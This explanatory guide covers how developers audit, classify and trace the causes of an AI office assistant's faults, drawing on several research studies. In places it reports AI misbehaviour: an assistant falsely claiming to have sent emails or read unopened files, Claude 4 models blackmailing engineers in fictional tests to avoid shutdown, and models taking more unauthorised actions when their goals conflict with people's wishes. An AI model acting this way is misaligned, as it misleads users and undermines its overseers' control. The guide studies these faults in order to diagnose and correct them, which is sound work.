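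Reviewers can mark a response as faulty, sound or ambiguous. Without the third option, they have to guess in unclear cases, and their guesses enter the training data as if they were certain. In the example above, suppose a third reviewer settles 50 of the 80 disagreements, 30 as faulty and 20 as sound. The totals are then 300 faulty responses, 170 sound and 30 ambiguous. The earlier estimate of 8,000 false rejections counted the ambiguous responses as sound. If they were all faulty, the estimate would be 6,800.

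Judge models can extend this work to the full 20,000 rejections, but several judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, and Kohli both estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective judges = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers and found a correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, though they would almost never have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

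Using models from different developers is therefore not enough to make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues tested a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model, each of which picked the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five smaller models with publicly available weights to a panel of six leading models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But this larger panel was slightly less accurate than the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone (91.5% against 93.3%), so a panel equivalent to more independent judges is not necessarily more accurate.

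The office assistant's developer could use two leading models and one of a quite different kind as judges, and have people review the responses on which they disagree. People should also check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, since agreement statistics can't reveal a mistake that every judge makes. The 500 responses people have already labelled show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share.

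### What to do with each result

| Result of the audit | Example | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and the filter's reason is right | The assistant claims to have sent an email but didn't | Keep |
| Faulty, but for another reason | The judge objects to the tone, but the real problem is a wrong total | Keep and correct the reason |
| Sound, and the filter was mistaken | The judge overlooked a record that the email was sent | Drop from the faults and repair the filter |
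| Sound, but the user wanted something else | The user decides afterwards that the summary should be in French | Drop, or use only for that user's preferences |
| Ambiguous | Reviewers can't agree whether a report is too long | Set aside and clarify the guidelines |

Acting on false complaints can make a model's output worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examines a system that reads tables and revises its output after complaints from a judge model. In a blind check of 48 selected complaints, 34 contradicted the correct table, 8 were right, 5 were partly right, and the author couldn't verify one. Earlier labels, made with a language model's help, classified 16 complaints that the system acted on as false and 12 as real. Quality fell after 13 of the false complaints and rose after 11 of the real ones.

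False rejections also show how to repair the filter. If many come from punctuation, a few lines of code that ignore it may be enough. Xu and colleagues add a small language model that rechecks only the answers their rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved the trained model's results by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and made each training step 6% slower. A second checker like this can recover correct answers, but it doesn't check the wrong answers that the first one passed, and it can accept wrong answers that the first one had correctly rejected.

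The developer should therefore test any repaired filter on confirmed faults as well as on false rejections. If a new version of the judge accepts 150 of the 170 sound responses but also accepts 100 of the 300 faulty ones, it has mostly become more lenient. As with the model, the developer should test the filter on entries that were not used to design the repair.

### The cost of a strict audit

A strict audit removes more false rejections but also discards more real faults. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (Qi and Wang, 2026), three judge models removed 36 of the 37 wrong labels among 100 audited failures, but kept only 30 of the 45 real errors.

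At those rates, the office assistant's developer would keep 8,000 of the 12,000 real faults and about 200 of the 8,000 false rejections. A more lenient audit might keep 11,400 real faults and 2,400 false rejections, so 17% of the remaining log would be false rejections. The strict audit is better for choosing training examples, because the model would learn something wrong from each false rejection. The lenient audit may be better for finding new kinds of fault, because a person will read the examples and can ignore the bad ones.

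A strict audit probably doesn't discard faults at random. Judges agree more easily about an obvious arithmetic mistake than about a missing clause in a contract. If the developer kept only unanimous cases, arithmetic mistakes would seem more common than they are, and missing clauses might disappear from the log. The developer should therefore count each kind of fault in the random sample that people labelled, and show the ambiguous cases separately.

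The developer should also keep the discarded entries and have someone read a few. In the strict version of this example, a random 100 of them would contain about 34 real faults.

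## Sorting the faults into kinds and testing that the kinds are real

Training changes a model's behaviour on many prompts at once, so a developer needs to know which faults belong together. The false claim about an email in the budget conversation may have much more in common with a false claim that a meeting is in the calendar than with a wrong total in another budget. A useful kind of fault would include both false claims, and someone who had seen neither could use its description to recognise the next one.

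To sort faults into kinds, developers can read a sample themselves, have a language model describe each fault, group similar faults mathematically, or write small programs that recognise particular faults. All of these methods can produce kinds that look convincing but don't fit new cases.

### Reading a sample by hand

The office assistant's audit confirmed 300 faults among the sampled rejections, about half of them in the part of the log set aside for diagnosis. The heavier sampling near the threshold also found 157 misses, about 80 of which are available for diagnosis. Two reviewers read all the cases available for diagnosis and write a short note on each, such as "says the contract has no penalty clause, but never opened the contract". They don't choose from a list at this stage, because a list made in advance can hide faults that nobody expected. They then group similar notes, define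 each group, and go through the cases again using the definitions.

The second reading usually turns up borderline cases, which show what each definition should leave out.

| Kind of fault | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to have read an unopened file | Describes the contents of a file without having opened it | The user pasted the text, or the assistant opened the file earlier in the conversation |
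| Reports work that never took place | Says it has sent, saved or booked something, with no matching tool call | The assistant only offers to do it |
| Uses an out-of-date fact | Gives an old price or rule as the current one | The user asked about the past |

People are good at noticing the unexpected. A reviewer might see that the assistant guessed what was in a contract from the file's name, for instance. But they can't read very many cases. If a kind makes up a share s of all faults, the chance that a random sample of n faults contains no example of it is

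(1 − s)ⁿ

If reviewers read 150 faults, the chance that they see no example of a particular kind is below 0.1% for a kind that makes up 5% of faults, but 22% for a kind that makes up 1%. They would need to read about 300 faults to bring the 22% down to 5%. Even then, they might see only one example, which is rarely enough to reveal a pattern.

Rare kinds may take even more reading to find than this suggests. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Architecture of Errors* that the number of known kinds grows at most with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. At the growth rate they use for planning, finding five more kinds would take about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more would take about 220 times as many. These multipliers are a rough guide at best, because the rate is based on the totals in published collections, and nobody has yet counted how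 many new kinds appear as people read more failures from one system.

Arbuzov and colleagues also point out that categories are labels chosen by researchers and only approximate whatever kinds really exist. They cite a study of programming tasks in which two labels, AssertionError and NameError, covered 86% of failures. In Python, an AssertionError usually means that a test's condition was false, so the label shows that the program gave a wrong result but not what is wrong with the program.

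### Having a model describe each fault

A language model can write the notes for thousands of faults. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) give a model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer, and correct answers that other models gave to the same question. The model lists what a correct solution needs and checks the wrong answer against each point, quoting the evidence. It then picks out the first major mistake, because one mistake often causes later ones, and writes a summary and a short label.

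Next, a model groups the labels into categories. It reads a batch of labels and their frequencies, then proposes categories with descriptions. It revises the categories as it reads more batches, then assigns every label to one of them. Repeating the process within a category produces subcategories.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets, and ended up with 17 categories. The most common, "Logical Reasoning Error", is so broad that a developer would have to look at its subcategories to write training examples for it. The second most common was leaving out something the question required, which earlier research had hardly discussed.

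The office assistant's log already contains material for this method. In the budget entry, a model can compare the false claim with six good responses to the same prompt. The merging stage is riskier because it builds the categories from the labels alone. If the assistant invents the end date of a contract it never opened, one label might be "wrong contract date" and another "did not use the file tool". The same fault could then end up in both "Factual Error" and "Tool/API Usage Error". Reviewers can find such splits by reading a few complete cases from each category.

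The developer can reuse the list of categories for later versions of the model and compare the results. A fixed list can't reveal a new kind of fault, so it should include a category for faults that don't fit the others, and someone should read the faults in it.

### Searching real conversations

Ordinary conversations usually have no reference answer, so Sheahan's study at OpenAI started from the user's mood. When the mood got worse, judge models explained what the assistant had done wrong, quoting the conversation, and then grouped the diagnoses into common themes. The mood only helped the judges decide where to look, and OpenAI did not optimise for it.

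Some of the faults would have been hard to find any other way. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data, without saying clearly whether to delete certain cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained that all their data had gone. In another conversation, the assistant ended eight messages in a row with the same offer to continue. A single offer is harmless, so a judge that read each message separately would have found nothing wrong.

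The judges found at least one problem partly by luck. A user had asked the assistant to rewrite increasingly intense messages asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged the conversation because it mistook the sender's distress, as described in the messages, for the user's own reaction.

Model Spec violations were about twice as common in conversations where the user's mood worsened, so these conversations are a good place to look for violations, but most may still be elsewhere. For example, if mood worsened in 10% of conversations, those would make up only 18% of the conversations with violations (0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.9)).

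Sheahan checked the method by comparing three ChatGPT models. The judges' findings matched what users and OpenAI had already reported. For example, GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. These differences remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a separate test, the judges rated the severity of faults from 0 to 7 in cases that human experts had also labelled. As a judge, GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older o3 model, and o3 did better than o1, both at matching the experts' ratings and at finding real faults without raising false alarms. Faults are rarer in ordinary use than in this test, so a larger share of the judges' findings there would probably be false alarms.

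The study reports how well the judges detected faults. It reports no retraining results, so it is not evidence that correcting these kinds of fault produces a better model.

### Grouping faults by similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. A clustering program can then find groups of nearby vectors among thousands of faults without predefined categories. But vectors made from prompts mostly group by topic, so conversations about budgets would end up together whether the assistant added numbers incorrectly or invented an email.

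*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) groups a model's failures by both the question and the fault in the answer. The system searches for questions that the model gets wrong, and uses tools such as web search and Python to establish the right answers. For each failure, GPT-5.2 describes how the model's answer differed from the correct one. An embedding model turns the question and this description into a single vector, and a clustering program finds dense groups of vectors and leaves out isolated failures.

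Before naming a cluster, the system collects a few failures from its centre and a few from its edge. It pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the model answered correctly. A language model then reads all these examples and describes the kind of fault. The failures at the centre show the usual mistake, and the pairs at the edge show where the model stops making it. Without the correct answers, the description could easily be too broad.

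For the office assistant, the responses at the centre of a cluster might be summaries of contracts it never opened. A response at the edge might describe an unopened spreadsheet when a user asks for an overview. In the nearest success, a user asks for the number in one cell, and the assistant opens the file. This contrast narrows the description of the fault from "has trouble with files" to "describes files without opening them when the user asks for an overview", which is more useful to someone writing corrected examples.

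To check the results, Huang and colleagues showed five people sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another. The annotators picked the odd one out 93% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They also gave the descriptions average scores above 4 out of 5 for being faithful to the evidence, specific and useful.

However, across five models, the system left between 32% and 51% of failures unclustered. These failures may still be important, because a serious fault may be rare or take many forms.

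Clusters also depend on the settings of the clustering program. Huang and colleagues tried a range of settings and found that pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one setting did so, on average, under 55% to 82% of them, depending on the model. They consider this stable, but at 55% many pairs must have been separated when the settings changed.

The number of clusters is not a reliable count of the kinds of fault either. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that these models fail in more varied ways. DeepSeek-V3.2 had 10 clusters averaging 10.8 failures each, and Llama 3.1 8B had 19 averaging 12.6. But since the clusters were similar in size, Llama may have had more of them mainly because it failed more often.

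Another way to keep topics from dominating is to group tasks by which models fail on them. *FailureScope* (2026) compares 18 models on 1,253 difficult tasks and finds that this pattern of failures groups the tasks better than their text does. The result was 25 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.119. For each task, the silhouette score is

(b − a) ÷ max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other tasks in the same cluster and b is the average distance to tasks in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are well separated and close to 0 when they overlap, so 0.119 is low. A test with randomly rearranged data found that the models' individual failure rates could not explain even this much structure. It is therefore unlikely that the clusters are pure chance, but their boundaries are blurred. A developer with only one model could try the same approach with several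 of its earlier versions.

### Writing small programs that recognise faults

A few lines of code can recognise some faults. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (May 2026), Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni generate such programs automatically and call them prefix filters. In one test, a model writes code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. A compiler separates valid code from invalid and groups the invalid code by error. Another language model reads examples of both and writes short Python programs to recognise the errors. The system keeps a program only if it flags invalid code and rarely flags valid code. If a program fails this check, the language model receives the reason and tries again.

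For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, 20 of these programs caught 74.2% of the invalid MLIR code, and the three most active caught 51.7%. One of them only searched for three operations that don't exist in MLIR, yet caught 35% of the model's errors. Learning started from just 50 samples of the model's code.

A program like this can check a million responses with little compute and always gives the same result for the same response. But it works best for faults with a fixed form, and creating it requires enough examples. The model Gemma3-12B wrote valid TypeScript code 95% of the time, which left only 25 invalid samples out of 500. The programs created from these samples caught just 4% of the model's errors.

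The programs may also be wrong for a different model. When Qwen2.5-1.5B began its TypeScript code with a space or an empty line, it almost always wrote nothing more, so a program could safely reject such code. Gemma often began valid code with an empty line, which the same program would have rejected. In MLIR, the programs caught 69.4% of errors by the model they came from and only 24.4% of errors by other models. The developer should therefore test the programs again whenever the model changes.

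New kinds of fault can also appear once the common ones are gone. Kim and colleagues used their programs to stop Qwen2.5-1.5B whenever its TypeScript code started to go wrong, without changing the model's weights. One syntax error fell from 260 of 500 samples to 7, but another error rose from 23 to 51. A second round of learning then produced a program to recognise the second error.

The office assistant's developer could write a program that flags responses describing an attached file when there is no record of the assistant opening it. The first version would probably also wrongly flag conversations in which the user had pasted the file's text. The developer would notice this by running the program on responses that reviewers had judged sound.

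### Comparing each kind with passed responses

Suppose the developer has corrected this program and now uses it to count the fault in the whole month's responses.

| | Responses | Claims to have read an unopened file | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Passed | 980,000 | 2,940 | 0.3% |

The fault is 20 times as frequent among rejected responses as among passed ones, so the filter does react to it. But 49 times as many responses pass as are rejected, and 2,940 of the 4,140 cases are among those that pass. The filter catches only 29% of these false claims, compared with about 40% of faults overall, so the developer needs to improve the filter as well as the model.

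The fault also looks more important after the comparison, because it accounts for 10% of the 12,000 deserved rejections but about 14% of the estimated 30,000 faults in all responses.

The passed cases may also differ from the rejected ones. The judge or the user may notice an invented summary that contradicts something the user said, but a plausible guess based on the file name "Lease renewal 2026" is more likely to pass. If the developer wrote corrected examples only from the rejected cases, the model might learn to avoid the obvious inventions and keep making the plausible ones.

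Comparison is even more important when a pattern describes the prompt instead of the fault. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures for this:

coverage = faulty responses with the pattern ÷ all faulty responses

error ratio = faulty responses with the pattern ÷ sound responses with the pattern

Suppose 30% of the office assistant's faults occur in conversations about spreadsheets, and so do 29% of its sound responses. Coverage is then 30%, and the error ratio is 9,000 ÷ 281,300, or 0.032. The ratio for all responses is 0.031 (30,000 ÷ 970,000), so spreadsheets are hardly more of a problem than anything else. They account for so many faults because users ask about them a lot.

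Stringham and colleagues looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which means at least one wrong answer in three. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by skill, only one skill met this threshold for GPT-4o, and it covered 11.2% of the model's errors. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, five skills met it and covered 37.6%. In another set of mathematics questions, every subject met the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so the subjects covered all of its errors, but knowing the subject did little to predict where the model would fail. The right threshold depends on the use. For the office assistant, where only 3% of responses are faulty, 0.5 would be much too high for most purposes.

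The researchers then tested whether automatic methods could rediscover these groups without the skill and subject labels. One method, which showed examples to a language model and asked it for patterns, came close, but a clustering method from earlier research did not. The methods also did no better with one pattern to find than with five. A developer who uses a single method should therefore expect its list to miss some important patterns.

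### How false patterns arise

If a developer tests enough candidate patterns, some will look real by chance. Suppose the office assistant's developer compares 250 rejected and 1,000 passed responses and tests 40 features of the prompts. At the usual 5% significance level, about two features would appear to matter even if none did, and the chance of at least one such false alarm would be 87% if the tests were independent (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

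One feature might be that the user wrote after 6 p.m., which applies to 31 of the rejected responses (12.4%) and 80 of the passed ones (8%). A difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold and seems convincing if this is the only feature tested. A simple correction for testing 40 features divides the threshold by 40, giving 0.125%, and the evening pattern no longer qualifies. If 15 of the rejected responses and 3 of the passed ones claim to have read an unopened file, the probability of that difference occurring by chance is well below the stricter threshold.

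A topic can also look like a kind of fault. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) had a language model find recurring failures in groups of similar problems. The most influential one in a group of basic mathematics problems was "Area Calculation". From this label, a developer can see which problems the model gets wrong, but not whether it chooses the wrong formula, misreads the diagram or multiplies incorrectly. A useful description would include the mistake as well as the topic. In problems about program loops, the leading failure was "Unconditional Update", which comes much closer to describing what the model does wrong.

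A persuasive name can make a weak pattern seem well understood. Huang and colleagues describe one kind of fault called "Constraint Drift in Relational Schema Design". In the example, a model designs a library database with a separate table for authors, then also stores the author in the table of books. Anyone can check this mistake. According to the description, the model appears to be matching common templates without checking them, but a cluster of wrong answers cannot establish that. Another kind is called "Bitwise Pipeline Slip & Inconsistent Verification", but readers can't check its published example because it has placeholders where the question and the numbers should be.

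The developer can give each kind of fault a plain name that leaves out any suspected cause. For example, "describes a file it did not open" is better than "tool avoidance", because the assistant may have tried to open the file and received no reply.

### Testing a kind on new material

A pattern almost always fits the cases that suggested it, so the developer needs to test it on cases that nobody has read. Reviewers have read only about 250 of the roughly 10,000 rejections in the diagnosis part of the log. The developer writes down the definition and the expected result, then draws 500 unread rejections and 2,000 unread passed responses. If the claim about unopened files is as common as it seemed, reviewers should find about 30 cases among the rejections and 6 among the passed responses. They might find 24 and 8, which would still suggest that the kind is real. If the evening pattern was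 a coincidence, the difference between rejected and passed responses will probably shrink or disappear. Nobody reads the data set aside for the final test.

The next test is whether someone else can use the description to identify the fault. A second reader, who took no part in the diagnosis, receives the description without examples and sorts a mixture of 20 responses with this kind of fault, 20 with other faults and 20 sound ones. Some of the responses with other faults should be on the same topics, or the reader could succeed by recognising contracts and spreadsheets. If the reader finds 18 of the 20 cases and wrongly adds two other responses, they agree with the original labels on 56 of 60 responses, a kappa of 0.85, and the description is clear enough to use. If they wrongly add 15, the description is too broad.

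This is harder than picking out an intruder, as Huang and colleagues' annotators did. People may be able to see that four failures resemble each other even when the written description of them is poor, and the training examples will depend on that description.

Finally, the developer writes new prompts that should trigger the fault. For the office assistant, these could be 100 requests for an overview of an attached file, with different subjects, file types and wording. Another 100 prompts make the same requests but include the text in the message, so the assistant doesn't need to open a file. The developer runs every prompt several times. If the assistant invents the contents of files in 22% of its responses to the first set and makes up facts in 1% of its responses to the second, the description predicts when the fault occurs. If both figures are about 1%, the kind may depend on a condition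 that the developer hasn't noticed, such as a file too large to open.

To test a kind of fault, Yang adds the suspected condition to problems the model solved and removes or simplifies it in problems the model got wrong. When several conditions may work together, Shapley values divide the effect among them. Suppose the assistant's responses are sound in 96% of cases when the file has an uninformative name and the user asks for a specific detail. The figure is 86% with an informative name, 90% with a request for an overview, and 70% with both. An informative name therefore lowers the figure by 10 points when the user asks for a detail and by 20 when the user asks for an overview, and its Shapley value is the average, 15 points. A request for an overview lowers the figure by 6 points when the name is uninformative and by 16 when it is informative, so its Shapley value is 11 points. The two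 values add up to the full drop of 26 points.

The order of importance is less reliable than the list of kinds. Yang repeated the analysis on small samples of 5 to 40 problems and measured the overlap between each pair of resulting lists, which is the number of kinds they shared divided by the number of different kinds across the two lists. The average overlap was at least 0.59. For comparison, two lists of five with four kinds in common would score 0.67. The rankings agreed much less, with average correlations ranging from 0 (no relation) to 0.71, where 1 means the same order. The developer should therefore decide what to repair first from how often each kind occurs in the random sample and how much harm it does.

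Some candidate kinds will fail these tests. If the second reader keeps confusing two kinds, the developer can merge them or rewrite their definitions. If new prompts trigger the fault only for contracts, the developer should limit the definition to contracts until there is evidence of the fault elsewhere. A fault that fits no kind, such as writing a macro that deletes a user's data, may still be serious enough to correct on its own.

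## Tracing a kind of fault to its cause

The office assistant sometimes describes a file it hasn't opened, which could have several causes. It may not know how to open that type of file. The user may have written "summarise this" without making clear whether "this" meant the attachment or a paragraph in the message. Some training examples may contain good summaries but leave out the tool calls that came before them, so the assistant learned to summarise without opening anything. A reward model may have scored confident summaries above honest reports that a file wouldn't open. Or the file tool may have failed throughout one training task, so guessing was the only way to get a good score.

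The right remedy depends on the cause of the fault. Examples of how to open a file would help an assistant that doesn't know how, but they would do little if the fault comes from a reward model that keeps favouring guesses.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or skill | The model fails in nearly every run, even on the difficult step alone | Supply the missing fact or step and run the prompt again |
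| Ambiguous or conflicting instructions | Small changes of wording make the fault come and go | Clarify one instruction at a time |
| Poor demonstrations | The fault appears after SFT, and the examples contain it | Remove or correct those examples and retrain |
| A reward that favours the fault | The fault grows during RL, and responses with it score higher | Compare scores on the same prompt, then retrain with a different reward |
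| A flawed training task | The fault is most common on work that resembles one task | Try to complete the task honestly, repair it and retrain |
| A gap in training | The fault appears in settings that training never covered | Add varied examples of the setting and test on different ones |

The cause of a fault is often not the obvious one. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier case in which a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language. Another model kept giving a wrong answer that contradicted its own working, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect label. More training in English or arithmetic would not have addressed the cause in either case.

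### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. A new model differs from the old one in many ways, so the timing of the increase was not enough to identify its cause.

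The next clue came with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added hidden instructions to their conversations. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. Per response, mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* makes the stronger claim that Nerdy "drove" those mentions. The count alone can't establish that, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. But the count gave OpenAI a good reason to examine how it had trained the personality.

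OpenAI then took responses that its models had written to the same task during RL, and compared the scores of those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of those that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style favoured responses with the creature words. This comes closer to showing a cause, because the comparison holds the task constant and RL makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the higher scores could produce the habit.

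The reward may have favoured the word "goblin" itself, or responses with goblins may have been more playful in general, which the reward was meant to encourage. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same response again would show which explanation is right. Either way, training would have made goblins more common, because RL reinforces whatever a high-scoring response contains.

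This did not explain why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training with and without those instructions, and found that the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only to Nerdy. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy responses to the others. The similar increases fit that conclusion, but some other change in training could have caused both.

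OpenAI also found that the habit could sustain itself through the training data. Responses from RL had gone into the examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A model trained on these examples would mention creatures more often, and some of its responses could end up in the next set. That would explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

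When OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. This is good evidence that the Nerdy instructions brought out many of the mentions, but not of how the model had acquired the habit. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered out examples with creature words, so a drop in the next model would not show which change had worked. The clearest test would be to train two models that differed only in whether the reward was used, but OpenAI reports no such experiment. Its explanation is still convincing, mainly because the comparison of scores fits well with where the goblins appeared.

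### Testing a cause by retraining

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained a model to test their explanation. They studied OLMo 2, whose developer had published its training data and intermediate versions. After training on 378,341 preference pairs, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. Before this training, the model almost always refused.

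To find the responsible pairs, the researchers used activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for the old response from those for the new one to get a direction for the change in behaviour. For each training pair, they likewise subtracted the worse response's activations from the better one's, then ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched the first. In some of the matching pairs, the judge model that graded the responses had rated a harmful answer above a refusal, so its mistakes had become part of the training data.

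Xiao and Aranguri then went back to the earlier version and repeated the training after changing 30,000 of the highest-ranked pairs. Removing these pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. Since the rest of the training stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the pairs contributed to the fault, though not that each one did. Every change required another full run of this training stage, so the researchers tested only one fault this way.

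An experiment that adds training is harder to interpret than one that removes a suspected cause. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered whether the training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had encouraged the blackmail, whether other training had generalised badly, or whether the safety training had left a gap. They now think the gap is the main cause, because nearly all the safety examples were chats without tools, while the tests let the model act through tools.

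Adding tool definitions to the training chats reduced the fault substantially, even though the users' requests didn't need the tools. This is only moderate evidence that a gap in the chats caused the fault, because good examples can suppress a fault whatever its cause. The fault also declined during further RL, which would be surprising if RL were the source.

### Phrases that mark a likely failure

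Wang and Chen (2026), in *Where RL Breaks*, look for clues in the wording of failed responses. They train small models by RL on questions with checkable answers, then search the models' written reasoning for phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers. For each phrase g, they calculate

a(g) = correct responses containing g ÷ all responses containing g

The researchers keep phrases that occur at least 20 times and in at least 0.1% of responses, merge near-duplicates and select those with the lowest accuracy. Some phrases will score badly by chance, so they measure accuracy again on responses from later in training.

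For OLMo 2 1B, a small model working on school mathematics, one such phrase was "Let's recheck". Only 5.6% of the 591 responses that contained it were correct. Responses with any of the low-accuracy phrases made up about 7% of the total, and 24% of them were correct, compared with 44% of the others. For the stronger Qwen3-4B on harder questions, the phrases referred to particular operations, such as "the inverse of A", which appeared in 56 responses, all of them wrong.

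Wang and Chen infer two different gaps in the earlier training. Qwen3-4B seems to lack a skill, such as inverting a matrix. OLMo 2 1B starts to check its work but can't recover. It apparently learned to write "Let's recheck" without learning what to do next. It can hardly have seen too few examples of such phrases, since the typical search phrase of this kind matched 57,000 documents in one collection of its training text.

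RL did little to correct this. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of responses with the low-accuracy phrases stayed between 5% and 7%. RL learns from the model's own successes, and the model rarely succeeded after using these phrases. Yet for 46% of the affected questions, at least one of the model's other responses was correct, so the model was able to answer those questions.

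The researchers then collected 35 million tokens of text containing the phrases, trained the original model on it and repeated the RL. For comparison, they did the same with an equal amount of text found using neutral phrases such as "step 1". The targeted text gave better results in 10 of 11 settings. When they added it before the last stage of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, the final score was 38.2%, compared with 36.2% for the neutral text and 37.4% for no extra text. These are averages of three runs, and single runs vary by about a point, so the advantage over neutral text is fairly clear but the advantage over no extra text could be chance.

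Training on more of the targeted text could make a model much worse. Qwen3-4B's average score on eight benchmarks, measured before RL, rose from 37.5% to 40.5% with 35 million tokens of the text but fell to 18.8% with a billion.

The missing skills improved most. Qwen3-4B's accuracy in responses containing "the inverse of A" rose from zero to 49.9%. OLMo 2 1B's accuracy in responses containing "Let's recheck" rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%, while the model used the phrase almost four times as often as before.

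Wang and Chen warn that their measure shows only association. A model may write "Let's recheck" because its reasoning has already gone wrong, in which case banning the phrase would not help. Inserting the phrase into other responses and measuring the effect would test whether it causes errors, but they leave that for future work. The repair's success doesn't establish the cause either. Neutral text raised accuracy after the marked phrases about as much as the repair did, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gain to correcting those particular failures.

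### Separating error from misalignment

The 2021 Codex paper counts a fault as misalignment if the model could have given the response the user wanted and could tell that the situation called for it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating worrying behaviour, sets a stricter standard, under which the model must have known that it was going against the user's intent. The following tests provide evidence about ability, knowledge and motive, but none is enough by itself.

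**Running the same prompt many times helps show whether a model can answer it.** The extra responses to the budget prompt showed that the office assistant could answer honestly, but a few runs can miss such an ability. If a model succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of five failures in a row is 59% (0.9⁵), but the chance of 30 in a row is only 4%. Occasional successes can also be lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) therefore counts a question as solvable only if the model answers it correctly more than half the time. By this standard, Qwen3-32B attempted questions it couldn't solve in 20% of cases and refused ones it could solve in 3.4%.

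Repeated runs also show whether the model keeps making the same mistake. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is inconsistency between answers. The paper associates bias with consistently pursuing a wrong objective, but a simple factual error can also cause it. For example, a model that has memorised last year's price will give the same wrong answer every time.

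**The developer can test for the necessary knowledge separately.** In a new conversation, they describe another assistant that has received an attachment and a request for an overview, then ask what it should do. If the office assistant nearly always answers "open the file", it probably knows what users expect. It may still have failed to apply that knowledge during the task, when it had no such question to remind it. If it answers wrongly, a mistaken idea of what users expect becomes a more likely cause.

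*When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) makes a similar separation in 121 failures by 11 models, all in cases where new information changed which action was right. A judge model scored whether each response took the information into account, and separately scored its reasons for refusing to act on it. The paper concludes that comprehension was not the main obstacle.

**Varying the wording and the incentives.** Karvonen and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a short program, and it gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only one of 30. Gemma could evidently do the calculation, but the misleading names led it to the wrong answer. Nothing suggests that it recognised the mistake, so this still counts as an error.

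In another of their cases, a model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions allowed "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. A developer who suspects the office assistant of hiding its failures should first check whether its instructions let it report them.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this approach on a much larger scale. Researchers varied 12 features of 11 test environments in over 600,000 runs with 23 models. If a clearer instruction removes a fault, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation. If the fault becomes more common when the model's assigned goal conflicts with what people want, misalignment becomes a more likely explanation. In the study, such conflicts multiplied the rate of unauthorised actions by roughly 1.5. Incentives accounted for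 about half of the changes in behaviour, though this share depends on which features the researchers chose to vary.

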